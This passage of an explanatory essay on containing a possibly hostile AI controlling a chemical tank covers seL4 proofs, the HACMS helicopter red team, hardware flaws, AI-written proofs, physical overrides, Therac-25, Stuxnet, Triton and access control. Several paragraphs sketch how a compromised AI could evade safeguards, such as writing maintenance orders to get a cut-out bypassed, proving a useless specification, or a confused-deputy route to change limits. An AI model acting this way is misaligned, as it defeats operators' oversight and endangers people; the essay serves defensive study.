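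The developers reply that assumptions are not defects, and that a short, explicit list is easier to review than many thousands of lines of code. That is fair, but the list is useful only to the extent that it matches the machine in use. The seL4 project says in its overview of the proofs that not every property holds on every processor and configuration. Sison describes another gap, between the formal specification and the reference manual. Programmers rely on the manual's English descriptions of what each kernel call does, but nobody had proved that the specification implies them. His group has almost finished such proofs for a few cases and will next prioritize the calls that seL4's Microkit programming libraries use.

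*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort of verifying seL4 at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Few owners of a heated tank would pay for that, but they can use seL4 without repeating the work because the proof covers the kernel and not the programs that run on it.

### A helicopter with an attacker on board

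DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Boeing had designed the original version for safety rather than security, and in 2013 a red team of professional hackers working for DARPA broke into it. Klein and colleagues write that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

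The helicopter has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, runs the camera and sends commands to the flight computer. In the original design, the mission software was a single large application on Linux, and nothing isolated the camera code from the code that sent those commands.

Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the rebuilding, in stages:

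1. They put the whole mission system, unchanged, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it made the next step possible.
2. They split the system into several partitions and allowed only the communication between them that the mission required.
3. They rewrote the most sensitive parts, including the encryption and the mission manager, as small programs that run directly on seL4. They used a programming language that rules out memory errors.
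4. They left the camera software on its old Linux system, inside a virtual machine, and assumed that it had holes.

After this, hostile camera software could at worst send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives. The other parts did not all have to be high quality either. The networking code, for instance, was ordinary C, but an attacker who took it over could only tamper with messages, and the encryption kept forged orders from reaching the flight computer.

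DARPA then gave the red team all the source code and documentation, and full administrator control of the camera's virtual machine. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, confirms in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the team installed its code there. The team had six weeks with the aircraft, according to a magazine article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, and failed to break out of the virtual machine or disrupt the aircraft's operation.

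In February 2017, the helicopter flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course. The safety pilot, whom the aviation regulator required to be on board, never touched the controls.

This is strong evidence that software can contain a compromised part. Anderson objected that when hired attackers fail to break a system, its security remains unknown. That objection applies less here because the red team was testing the assumptions around a proof, not replacing the proof. But the proof did not cover the whole aircraft. Klein and colleagues concede that the step from the kernel's theorems to "only authorised commands reach the flight computer" was an informal argument. They also assumed the encryption was strong and, in the quadcopter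 version of the design, excluded radio jamming from consideration.

Where the red team started also matters. They began in the camera, which had no authority over the flight controls. If they had begun in the mission manager, they would have had a legitimate channel to the flight computer, and seL4 would have delivered their commands. The tank's scheduler is more like the mission manager than the camera, because its job is to set the temperature. Isolation and the gateway together keep the temperature between 20 and 110°C. Within that range, a compromised scheduler can still spoil every batch, or heat two chemicals to 80°C, a temperature at which they react violently.

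### Flaws in the hardware

All these safeguards depend on the same processor and memory. Eleven months after the Mesa flight, researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a way modern processors save time. When a program reaches a fork, the processor guesses which path it will take and starts work before it knows. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data loaded during that work can remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. Because cached data arrives sooner, an attacker can time memory accesses to infer what the discarded work touched, which may include secrets that the memory tables should have protected.

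A kernel can't easily prevent this, because kernels and proofs are based on the processor's official description, which covers what each instruction does but not how long it takes. Sison describes the general case, a faster version of Lampson's load channel, in which a Trojan program and a spy program share no memory. The Trojan signals by filling or not filling the cache, and the spy detects the signal by measuring how fast its own code runs.

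The remedy is to give each program its own share of such hardware or, where that is impossible, to wipe it at every switch between programs and then wait until a fixed time before continuing. Researchers who tested this on Intel-type (x86) and ARM processors found that the hardware lacked instructions to wipe some of its internal state, so the kernel could not close certain channels. Sison's group and ETH Zürich have since worked on an experimental processor with the missing instructions. The group is still working on a proof that seL4 closes the timing channels on such hardware.

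Spectre lets a program read memory it shouldn't, and Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, lets a program change it. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge, and the rows of cells are so close together that accessing one row over and over can disturb its neighbours until some of their bits flip. A program can therefore alter memory it has no permission to write to, without attempting a write that the processor's tables would block. The integrity theorem still holds for the mathematical model, where memory changes only when something writes to it, but the chip doesn't always behave that way. Manufacturers have added countermeasures, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

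Isolation is still useful despite these two flaws. The scheduler would have to flip the right bit in the right place, which is much harder than exploiting a careless container setting. But an adversary with plenty of time on the same chip can try attacks that no proof about the kernel rules out. Moving the gateway to its own small computer prevents attacks through these two flaws, because the scheduler then shares neither a cache nor a memory chip with it. This might cost less than an afternoon of an engineer's time for one tank, but it would cost much more for a company that rents out thousands of shared servers.

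### What cheaper proofs change

Formal proof was long out of reach for almost everybody, because verifying one small kernel took twenty person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this because language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. A model may produce nonsense, but the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. This is especially useful when the model may be hostile. As with proof-carrying code, the owners can accept a proof from a model they don't trust, provided they trust the checker and understand what the model has proved.

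In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude, working with Theorem, another company, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, using their machine code rather than their source code. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The libraries belong to a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every input up to some size, not just the sample that fuzzing tries.

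The proofs cover 239 of these test programs and show that each exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the proofs at a billion lines, about 5,000 times as many as seL4 needed. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete run of a Linux program on x86, the processor family found in most servers. AI models and human experts worked on that proof together.

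Memory errors are among the most common ways out of a sandbox. If models can prove that the code imitating disks and network cards is free of them, virtual machines should become considerably harder to escape, and this could happen quickly.

Proving that a program never crashes would not prove containment. It is a much weaker result than seL4's integrity theorem, and a gateway that never crashes may still forward a value it should block, such as 150. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes specifying what to prove and modelling the system correctly. They work for a company that sells verification, but Keles, who is optimistic about the field, also warns that verified systems can have bugs. If a hostile model writes both the specification and the proof, it can prove something true but useless, so someone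 else has to write the specification or at least read it carefully.

The specification for the tank's gateway is one line: forward nothing outside 20 to 110. Nobody has a complete specification for the whole of Linux, and its code is thousands of times longer than seL4's. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, from the newsletter astrangeattractor, treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets for verification. Making code easier to prove also doesn't stop an administrator from granting a container too much privilege, the sort of mistake that AISI's models exploited most reliably. A proof can cover the settings too, and the seL4 group has built tools for that, but someone first has to write down which permissions are right.

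The tank's owners may soon be able to afford a verified gateway that runs on a verified kernel on its own small computer. The scheduler would then be very unlikely to get a setting of 150 through to the controller. The gateway still would not control a temperature sensor that reads 40 degrees low, or the laptop the maintenance engineer uses to load new code.

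## What do physical overrides add, and how have they failed?

The tank's owners can fit a thermal switch, or cut-out, that depends on neither the controller's temperature sensor nor the maintenance engineer's laptop. The switch contains a small disc of two bonded metals. At a certain temperature, the disc snaps into the opposite curve and pushes a pair of contacts apart. The metals and the shape of the disc determine that temperature, which is fixed at the factory.

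Suppose the owners clamp a 115°C cut-out to the steel tank and run the heater's power cable through it. Current reaches the heater only while both the controller's relay and the cut-out are closed. The controller can still turn the heater off at any time, but its code can't keep the heater on once the cut-out opens, because the circuit is broken. Even though the attacker overwrote 120 with 200, the tank stops heating at about 115°C.

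The disc has no memory to overwrite and no input except heat, so neither an attacker's skill nor an AI model's intelligence helps against it. It also meets Anderson's requirement that a safeguard be small enough to test completely. To test it, an electrician can lower it into hot oil next to a thermometer and note the temperature at which it clicks.

It still has to be fitted with care. The gateway lets through settings up to 110°C and the danger starts at 120°C, so the cut-out has ten degrees to work in. If its switching temperature varies by three degrees either way, it may open anywhere from 112 to 118°C, and heat left in the element will warm the liquid a little further. A lower setting would leave more margin but would interrupt honest batches. The cut-out should also stay open until somebody presses a reset button on it, since otherwise it would close as the tank cooled and a hostile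 controller could keep the liquid near 115°C for days. And it should break the power cable itself. If it only released the relay that the controller uses, a relay with welded contacts would defeat both safeguards at once. (Software can cause that, by switching a relay far more often than its maker intended.)

A relief valve protects against excess pressure, whatever causes it. It opens when the pressure multiplied by the area of the valve's opening exceeds the force of the spring. With an opening of 4 square centimetres and a 100-newton spring, that happens at 250,000 pascals (2.5 bar) above atmospheric pressure. The valve also has to release vapour as fast as the heater can make it, so a bigger heater may need a bigger valve.

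Both devices protect only against the hazard they were chosen for. If a compromised scheduler heats the two chemicals that react violently at 80°C, the cut-out stays closed, and a valve sized for the heater may be much too small for the reaction.

### Buttons, keys and one-way links

An emergency stop button relies on a person to notice the danger. Pressing a hardwired button forces apart contacts in the machine's power circuit or in the circuit of a relay that supplies the power. A button on a screen, or a physical button wired to a computer's input, only sends a request to software.

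IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows two kinds of emergency stop: category 0, which cuts the power at once, and category 1, which leaves the power on while the machine brakes and then cuts it. Braking is safer for a machine like a heavy saw, whose blade might otherwise spin for minutes. However, the software in the motor's drive usually does the braking, and it may itself be compromised. Designers can add a timer relay that cuts the power after, say, five seconds, whether or not the blade has stopped. The tank's heater needs a category 0 stop. If the tank has a cooling pump, the button should probably leave the pump running.

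Some controllers have a key switch and accept new code only when the key is turned to "program". How much protection this gives depends on the wiring, and switches that are wired differently may look identical from the front of the cabinet. If the key breaks the electrical line that writes to the program memory, no message from the network can replace the code while the key is at "run". If the controller's software instead checks the key's position and enforces the restriction, the protection lasts only as long as that software is intact.

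A one-way network link, or data diode, has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other, with nothing to send light back. The tank's temperatures can reach the office, but no command can come back through the link. This keeps remote attackers away from the equipment that forces a safe state, though the link is not itself an override because it doesn't force one. The drawback is that the office computer can't request a lost message again, and software updates have to arrive some other way, often on a laptop that somebody carries past the link.

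### The Therac-25 overdoses

Some of the best evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built with fewer of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died of the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

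The machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about a hundred times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it went straight into the patient.

The earlier Therac-20 could work without its computer, which only added convenience. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks helped prevent unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL moved much of this protection into software and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave, without justification, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy.

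Two of the overdoses took place at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator typed X for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor back and changed the X to E for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time the software failed to register such a change. The software moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the X-ray beam settings.

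AECL was preparing a fix for this when a different error caused another patient to receive an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable's position only if a counter was not zero. The counter went up by one on every pass through the set-up routine, and because it was a single byte, it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, so the software skipped the check. AECL's measurements suggested that the patient could have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

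The unspread beam overwhelmed the ion chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. After many malfunctions the machine only paused, and the operator could resume treatment with a single key. AECL meanwhile told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the Tyler deaths, but its hardware interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone. This is close to a natural experiment, because the Therac-25 had the error but lacked the interlocks. The comparison is imperfect because the machines differed in other ways and nobody established which errors caused the Therac-25's first three overdoses.

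The Therac-25 accidents are weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker, unlike a programming error, can look for a way around an interlock and try something else when the first attempt fails. An attacker with control of a Therac-20 might also have chosen a harm that its interlocks didn't cover, such as giving every cancer patient a fifth less radiation than the doctor prescribed. The lesson still partly applies to attacks, because an interlock that works independently of the software will stop a dangerous beam whether a mistake or an attacker turned it on.

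The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not be relied on to keep the Therac-25 safe. AECL added a hardware interlock for the turntable and a circuit that stopped the beam after one excessive pulse. As AECL first described it, the circuit worked independently of the software but still took its signal from the ion chambers, so it was only partly separate. A clinic in Vancouver had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. In *The Therac-25*, a review published thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found that software still often replaced hardware backups and often controlled those that remained.

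### Stuxnet and a digital protection system

Attackers used the Stuxnet malware to take over a system whose only purpose was to protect equipment at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyzes both the malware and the plant.

The plant's centrifuges spun uranium gas at 63,000 revolutions per minute and broke down often. When one began to vibrate, the protection system closed the valves around it so its neighbours could keep running. If the system isolated too many centrifuges in one group, the gas pressure rose, and the system opened an exhaust valve to relieve it. This was a clever way to run unreliable machines, but it relied on programmable controllers to operate the valves.

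An early version of Stuxnet, submitted to a virus-scanning service in 2007, could infect those controllers. During an attack it blocked the flow of gas out of the centrifuges and kept the exhaust valves shut, so the pressure rose. It also replayed a short recording of normal sensor readings to the controllers' original program and the control-room screens, which hid the rising pressure from the operators and the software alarms. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out gradually, because if hundreds had failed at once, the Iranian engineers would easily have found the cause.

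The exhaust valves served as relief valves, but they opened only on a signal from a digital device. A spring-loaded valve would have been much harder to compromise. However, an ordinary one that vented to the open air would never have opened, because the gas is kept close to a vacuum and, at room temperature, turns solid at about a tenth of atmospheric pressure. The valve would have had to discharge into the plant's evacuated dump system and respond to a very small rise in pressure.

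In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method that left the protection system alone and changed the speed of the rotors. In one run the malware raised the speed to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later, another run lowered it to 120 and then raised it again. Langner found that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only in the pressure attack, although many accounts say it did so in the speed attacks too. In the speed attacks it suspended the controller's normal program, so any screen that showed the speed would have kept showing the last normal value.

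A mechanical overspeed trip, which stops a motor that turns too fast, would have protected the centrifuges at Natanz, according to *An Effect-Centric Approach to Assessing the Risks of Cyber Attacks* (Choi, Gallagher and Harry, 2020). The paper scores a system's vulnerability by multiplying together the digital fractions of its components. The controllers, displays and speed control at Natanz were all fully digital, so the score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A purely mechanical trip would add a factor of 0, which would reduce the score to 0.

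The formula is based on the idea that a software attack can't get through a part with no software. But it gives zero even if that part doesn't address the attack. An overspeed trip would have cut short the run at 84,600 but done nothing about the run at 120. Stopping a centrifuge also takes its rotor through speeds at which it vibrates and may break, and an attacker who knew about the trip could have triggered it.

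The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Choi and colleagues write that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Langner points out that no information is available on how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. But the code shows the attackers' aim, and that they had found a way to turn a digital protection system against the equipment it protected.

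### Triton and the key left in "program"

Many chemical plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware now called Triton. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers got in through the plant's office and control networks. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

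Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety controllers, which might have let them prevent an emergency shutdown. But the malware contained bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators then found the malware.

The controllers that Triton attacked had a physical key switch. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, which calls Triton TRISIS, reports that someone had left the key in the "program" position while the plant was operating. With the key at "run", the controllers would not have accepted arbitrary changes to their logic, and the attack would have been much harder.

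Each controller also had three processors that voted on every decision, and it took out of service any processor whose output differed from the other two. This works well against a random fault in one processor, but not against an attacker who changes the logic, because all three processors run the same logic and will produce the same wrong output.

The shutdown was partly a success for safety engineering, because designers of safety controllers prefer an unnecessary stop to a missed one. But the attackers' mistakes caused it, and they might have corrected those mistakes in a later version. They evidently wanted to learn from the episode, because after the August attack they broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

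Dragos adds that control of the safety system is not enough to cause an explosion. The attackers would also have had to push the process into a dangerous state at a point where no mechanical device would prevent it. That takes more detailed knowledge of the plant than anyone is likely to get from its networks alone. Dragos considered a needless shutdown easier to cause and more likely.

The FBI advises plants to audit the physical keys, lock the controllers in cabinets and show operators an alarm whenever a key is in the "program" position. It also recommends a one-way link for any application that needs data from the safety system. Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, fixed the vulnerability in June 2018, but older models were still in use when the FBI wrote in 2022.

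### When nobody uses the override

The tank's thermal cut-out works whether or not anyone is watching, but an emergency stop helps only if somebody notices a problem, and a compromised system may also control the screens that would show it.

Noise could also have alerted the operators at Natanz. A hall full of centrifuges would have sounded very different as they slowed from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a standstill. Langner notes that experienced staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets. In *Stuxnet and the vital role of critical infrastructure operators and engineers*, Hagerott (2014), a former chief nuclear engineer in the US Navy, blames the operators for their lack of vigilance. He wants operators to know their machines well enough to notice physical signs that contradict the screen. That is good advice, but a lot to ask of people who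 had grown used to centrifuges breaking down.

A cheap independent instrument is easier to rely on than a trained ear. In 2003 an untargeted computer worm called Slammer got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and for almost five hours the operators couldn't see the display of the reactor's main safety readings. Choi and colleagues report that an analogue backup kept printing reliable readings throughout. They score this case as zero as well, which seems generous, because a printout protects a reactor only if somebody reads it and knows what to do. The tank's owners could fit a dial thermometer and tell the operator to press the stop button if the dial and the screen disagree by more than five degrees.

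People also disable safeguards that get in their way. Leveson was surprised by how many newer safety-critical systems had unsafe interface features, such as letting operators turn off an alarm without any sign that it was off, so the next shift couldn't know. Disabling a physical device may take only a piece of wire. If the tank's cut-out ruins a good batch every week, somebody will eventually bridge its contacts and forget to remove the wire.

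The AI model that runs the heating schedule can't bridge the cut-out itself, but if it writes the maintenance orders, it could report that the cut-out is faulty and ask a technician to bypass it until a spare arrives. A human insider could give the cut-out a false reading without using a wire or touching any code, by unclipping it from the steel and leaving it hanging in cool air.

### When stopping is dangerous

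Cutting the power makes the tank safe because a cold tank is harmless. Switching off an aircraft's computers in flight does not make it safe, so the last safeguard in the tests of Boeing's unmanned helicopter was a safety pilot who could take over the controls.

Even an override that works as designed may leave people in flight worse off. In March 2019 a faulty sensor led the software of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The pilots used two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor the software was driving. This stopped the software from pushing the nose down further, but the pilots needed the same motor to bring the nose back up. The alternative was a hand wheel, which they could not turn at the speed the aircraft was flying. They apparently switched the motor back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.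 This was an accident, but an attacker could exploit the same dependence on the motor.

Nuclear reactors have a related problem. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel goes on producing heat for days and needs cooling. An override that also stopped the cooling pumps would cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A hospital's power supply can't simply stop either. (Shutting down a data centre to stop one AI model is a milder case, since it also stops everyone else's work.)

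For such systems, the override has to hand control to something simpler that can keep the essential function going, such as a pilot, a tank of water that drains by gravity, or staff who can work the valves by hand. This kind of override is harder to build than a switch, and the people involved have to practise.

### Separating safety from control

IEC 61511 is the main standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, which include oil refining and chemicals. Under it, engineers work out how dangerous each hazard is and how far other protections reduce the risk, and the safety system must provide the rest of the reduction needed. Like HSE, the standard calls for the safety system to be independent of the ordinary control system, as the 120°C check would be if it ran on its own small computer.

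The standard doesn't require any of this to be mechanical, and most large safety systems are programmable, which lets them combine many signals and report their own faults. But even if two computers are separate enough that one keeps working when the other breaks down, the same attacker may be able to compromise both. To keep an attacker out, they must also not share a network, a password or an engineer's laptop. Langner writes that the features that make safety systems reliable, such as redundancy, "were never designed to withstand a cyber attack". The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a requirement to assess the security risks to the safety system.

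Many plants have connected their safety systems to the control network. Dragos explains that a shared network saves on wiring and support and lets operators see the safety system's readings on their usual screens. But anyone who breaks into the control network can then attack the safety controllers directly. Some owners place a firewall between the two that allows data to be read but blocks new programming. Engineers then have to walk to the safety workstation to make changes, but changes should be rare. A completely separate network is safer still, but the plant loses safety readings that could help in running the process.

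### Designing out the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, promotes an approach called cyber-informed engineering. Engineers who use it assume that an attacker may get through the digital defences. They work out the worst thing the attacker could make the equipment do, then change the equipment so that it can't do it.

The tank's owners could choose a weaker heater. Suppose the tank loses 50 watts for each degree it is above room temperature. In a room at 20°C, holding the liquid at 115°C takes 95 × 50 = 4,750 watts. A heater of exactly that power can't heat the liquid above 115°C, because at that temperature the tank loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. An attacker who controls every computer on the site still can't change this limit.

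This would make heating very slow near the top of the range. The margin is also fragile. If the room warmed to 30°C, the highest possible temperature would rise to 125°C, and an insider could have the same effect by adding insulation. The owners would therefore still want the cut-out. Choi and colleagues rank this sort of protection, in which the physics of the process prevents the harm, as probably the strongest against a cyber attack and perhaps the hardest to add to an existing plant. They consider written procedures perhaps the weakest, because people make mistakes when following them.

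Idaho National Laboratory has recently been turning the idea into something other organisations can apply. Its September 2025 report, *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, defines engineered controls as measures that act "directly at the physical and algorithmic levels". Algorithmic controls call for some caution, because an algorithm in a compromised controller is no safer than the original 120°C limit. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy, which funds the laboratory, published a collection of engineered controls called the *Engineering Controls Database*.

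*Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes a scoring scheme that American states can use when they give grants for energy projects. The scheme awards one to three points on each of twelve principles. For engineered controls, a project that relies on digital protection alone gets one point, and a project with manual overrides or fail-safes for all critical functions gets three. The guide also suggests asking applicants how they would run the system without automation, for example if a small local grid had to supply a hospital for seven days.

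All this is voluntary so far. The guide's sample weighting gives cyber-informed engineering 5% of a proposal's total score, and states may leave it out. The programme is also trying to influence wider standards. *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Lampe, 2026), a May 2026 presentation published by NIST, addresses what Lampe regards as a gap in the agency's catalogue of security controls.

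### Cost and false trips

Physical safeguards cost money, and the benefit is hard to see in a year when nothing goes wrong. Leveson and Turner observed in 1993 that more companies were deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense. Choi and colleagues similarly say that owners of older nuclear plants don't want to pay for cyber-security unless somebody convinces them that the threat is real. Analogue equipment also becomes obsolete and expensive to maintain. As a compromise, many older reactors use digital equipment for control and keep analogue equipment for safety, while the newest designs are digital throughout.

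Culler and colleagues reply that cyber-informed engineering lowers the total cost of ownership because it prevents expensive outages and later alterations. The claim comes from the programme's own developers, but it is plausible for simple equipment, since a thermal cut-out costs very little compared with a ruptured tank. It is less obviously true of a refinery with hundreds of hazards, where every device needs its own calculation and regular testing.

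The other objection is that safeguards can stop systems that are working properly. At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in 2008, an engineer updated software on a business-network computer. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control network, which wrongly registered a sudden drop in the reactor's water and started a shutdown. A plant loses production during a false shutdown like this. Requiring two of three sensors to agree before a shutdown makes false ones rarer, but two failed sensors can then block a necessary one.

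An attacker may cause such trips deliberately. Dragos thought this was the most likely outcome of an attack on a safety system, since it takes much less knowledge than causing an explosion. A one-way link or a purely mechanical trip makes it harder to do from outside, but an attacker who controls the tank's controller can still heat the liquid to 115°C every night and set off the cut-out.

For the tank's owners, a spoiled batch is far better than an explosion, so the cut-out is worth having even if an attacker can trigger it. For a hospital or a power grid, the shutdown may be the harm the attacker wants. Even at the tank, somebody has to press the reset button every morning. After a week or two, that person may consider bridging the contacts, so the owners need to decide who is allowed to open the cabinet.

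## What can access control do against someone already inside?

Suppose the tank's owners lock the cut-out's cabinet and give the key only to an electrician. Operators can still press the reset button, which sticks out through the door, but they can't bridge the contacts. The lock only limits what a dishonest operator can do; it doesn't make anyone more honest or keep attackers off the network. Access control in software works the same way. Someone who takes over an account or a program gets its permissions, and can do only what those permissions allow.

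A thief with the operator's password can spoil batches by choosing bad temperatures, but needs the maintenance engineer's password to replace the controller's code. If everyone on the site logs in as the engineer to save time, stealing anyone's password lets the thief replace the code.

### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers, four of which matter most here. They offered the principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one may still be sound, but it deserves close scrutiny.

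*Least privilege* means that each program and user has only the permissions the job requires. The tank's scheduler needs to read the temperature and propose settings, but not to load code or send email. The maintenance engineer loads code perhaps twice a year, so the owners can grant that permission for an afternoon and then withdraw it. Least privilege also helps after an incident, because if the limit changes overnight and only one laptop can load code, investigators know to check that laptop first.

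*Complete mediation* means that something checks every access to every object, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder stress that this includes access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A gateway that inspects all new code arriving over the network achieves little if the controller also has a service socket that accepts code unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering earlier decisions. If the gateway checks an engineer's permission at eight in the morning and relies on the result all day, an engineer dismissed at ten can still load code at four.

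*Fail-safe defaults* means that nobody has access until somebody grants it. Suppose the owners instead give the gateway a list of forbidden commands, and a software update later adds a command that recalibrates the temperature sensor. The new command isn't on the list, so the scheduler can use it to make 140°C read as 95°C. With a list of permitted commands, the new one would not work until somebody added it. Mistakes are also easier to find when access is denied by default. People complain when a system wrongly refuses them, but access allowed by mistake can go unnoticed for years because honest users have no reason to try it.

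*Separation of privilege* means that an important action needs two keys, which can be given to different people or programs so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to trigger the action. On the tank, the controller could be set to accept new code only if both the engineer and the production manager have digitally signed it. The two signatures have to be independent, because an administrator who can reset both passwords could sign as both people.

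### Two people for one job

Under a two-person rule, two authorised people have to perform an action together. Separation of duties divides a longer process so that nobody can complete it alone. One engineer might write the tank's new code while another reviews and loads it. Someone other than the electrician who maintains the cut-out should test it, or a forgotten wire across its contacts could stay there indefinitely. In each case a dishonest insider has to recruit, trick or threaten a colleague, which takes time and risks exposure.

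Much of the public evidence about these rules comes from cases where they failed. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects such cases for managers of nuclear sites. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves went to the managers' homes dressed as policemen, seized their families and forced both men to help. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Vetting could not have prevented the robbery, since even a loyal employee may give in to protect their family.

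Having two people present also fails if they conspire with each other. In 1984 officials reorganised the security of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, to stop attacks from outside. Two of her bodyguards, one of them a long-standing favourite of hers, then conspired to kill her.

Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes in which conspiracies of insiders made up about 10%. If most of the others were committed by one insider, a two-person rule would have hindered a large majority, although some of those insiders would have looked for a partner. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group. Guards carried out 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in the crime database, so hiring more guards also increases the number of potential thieves.

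None of this shows how often a two-person rule works. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases to illustrate mistakes, and an insider who gives up because they can't get the second key leaves no case to study.

Their cases are better evidence about why organisations fail to use the controls they have. Managers who think of their staff as an elite find it hard to suspect anyone, and colleagues have reasons to keep quiet. One study of computer sabotage by insiders found that 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or co-worker. That figure doesn't show how well such worries predict sabotage, because it leaves out employees who caused concern but never sabotaged anything. The case of Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, is stronger evidence. He had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years, yet every formal review of him was positive.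 Removing him would have been slow and unpleasant, and he was about to move to another base anyway.

Money can have the same effect. Until 2003, the company that guarded the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee received bonuses for doing well in mock attacks. Its managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target.

Insiders also know the controls from practice. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him, and his job gave him permission to do so. A numbered seal on the cabinet door might not reveal tampering to the tank's owners. Researchers tested 120 common types of seal and found a way to defeat every one without detection, in about five minutes on average and with materials from a hardware shop.

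### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its permissions even when nobody has taken it over. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler that the company kept in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded its usage statistics in a file in that directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

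The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer discovered the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a flaw in each. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the company added another. The underlying problem was that the compiler had permissions from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given request. The engineers added a command for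 switching between the two, but some programs soon needed permissions from more than two sources.

His solution was the capability, the same unforgeable permission for one object that seL4 uses. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would give it a capability for the output file. The customer would have no capability for the billing file and so couldn't pass one to the compiler, which wouldn't need to check any names.

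The tank could have a confused deputy as well. Suppose a backup program can write to the controller's settings file because it must restore that file after a crash. It also saves daily reports for any program that requests one. The scheduler can't write to the settings file, but it can request a report and give the settings file as the destination. If the report contains the right text, the limit changes. With capabilities, the scheduler would need a capability for the settings file to make that request.

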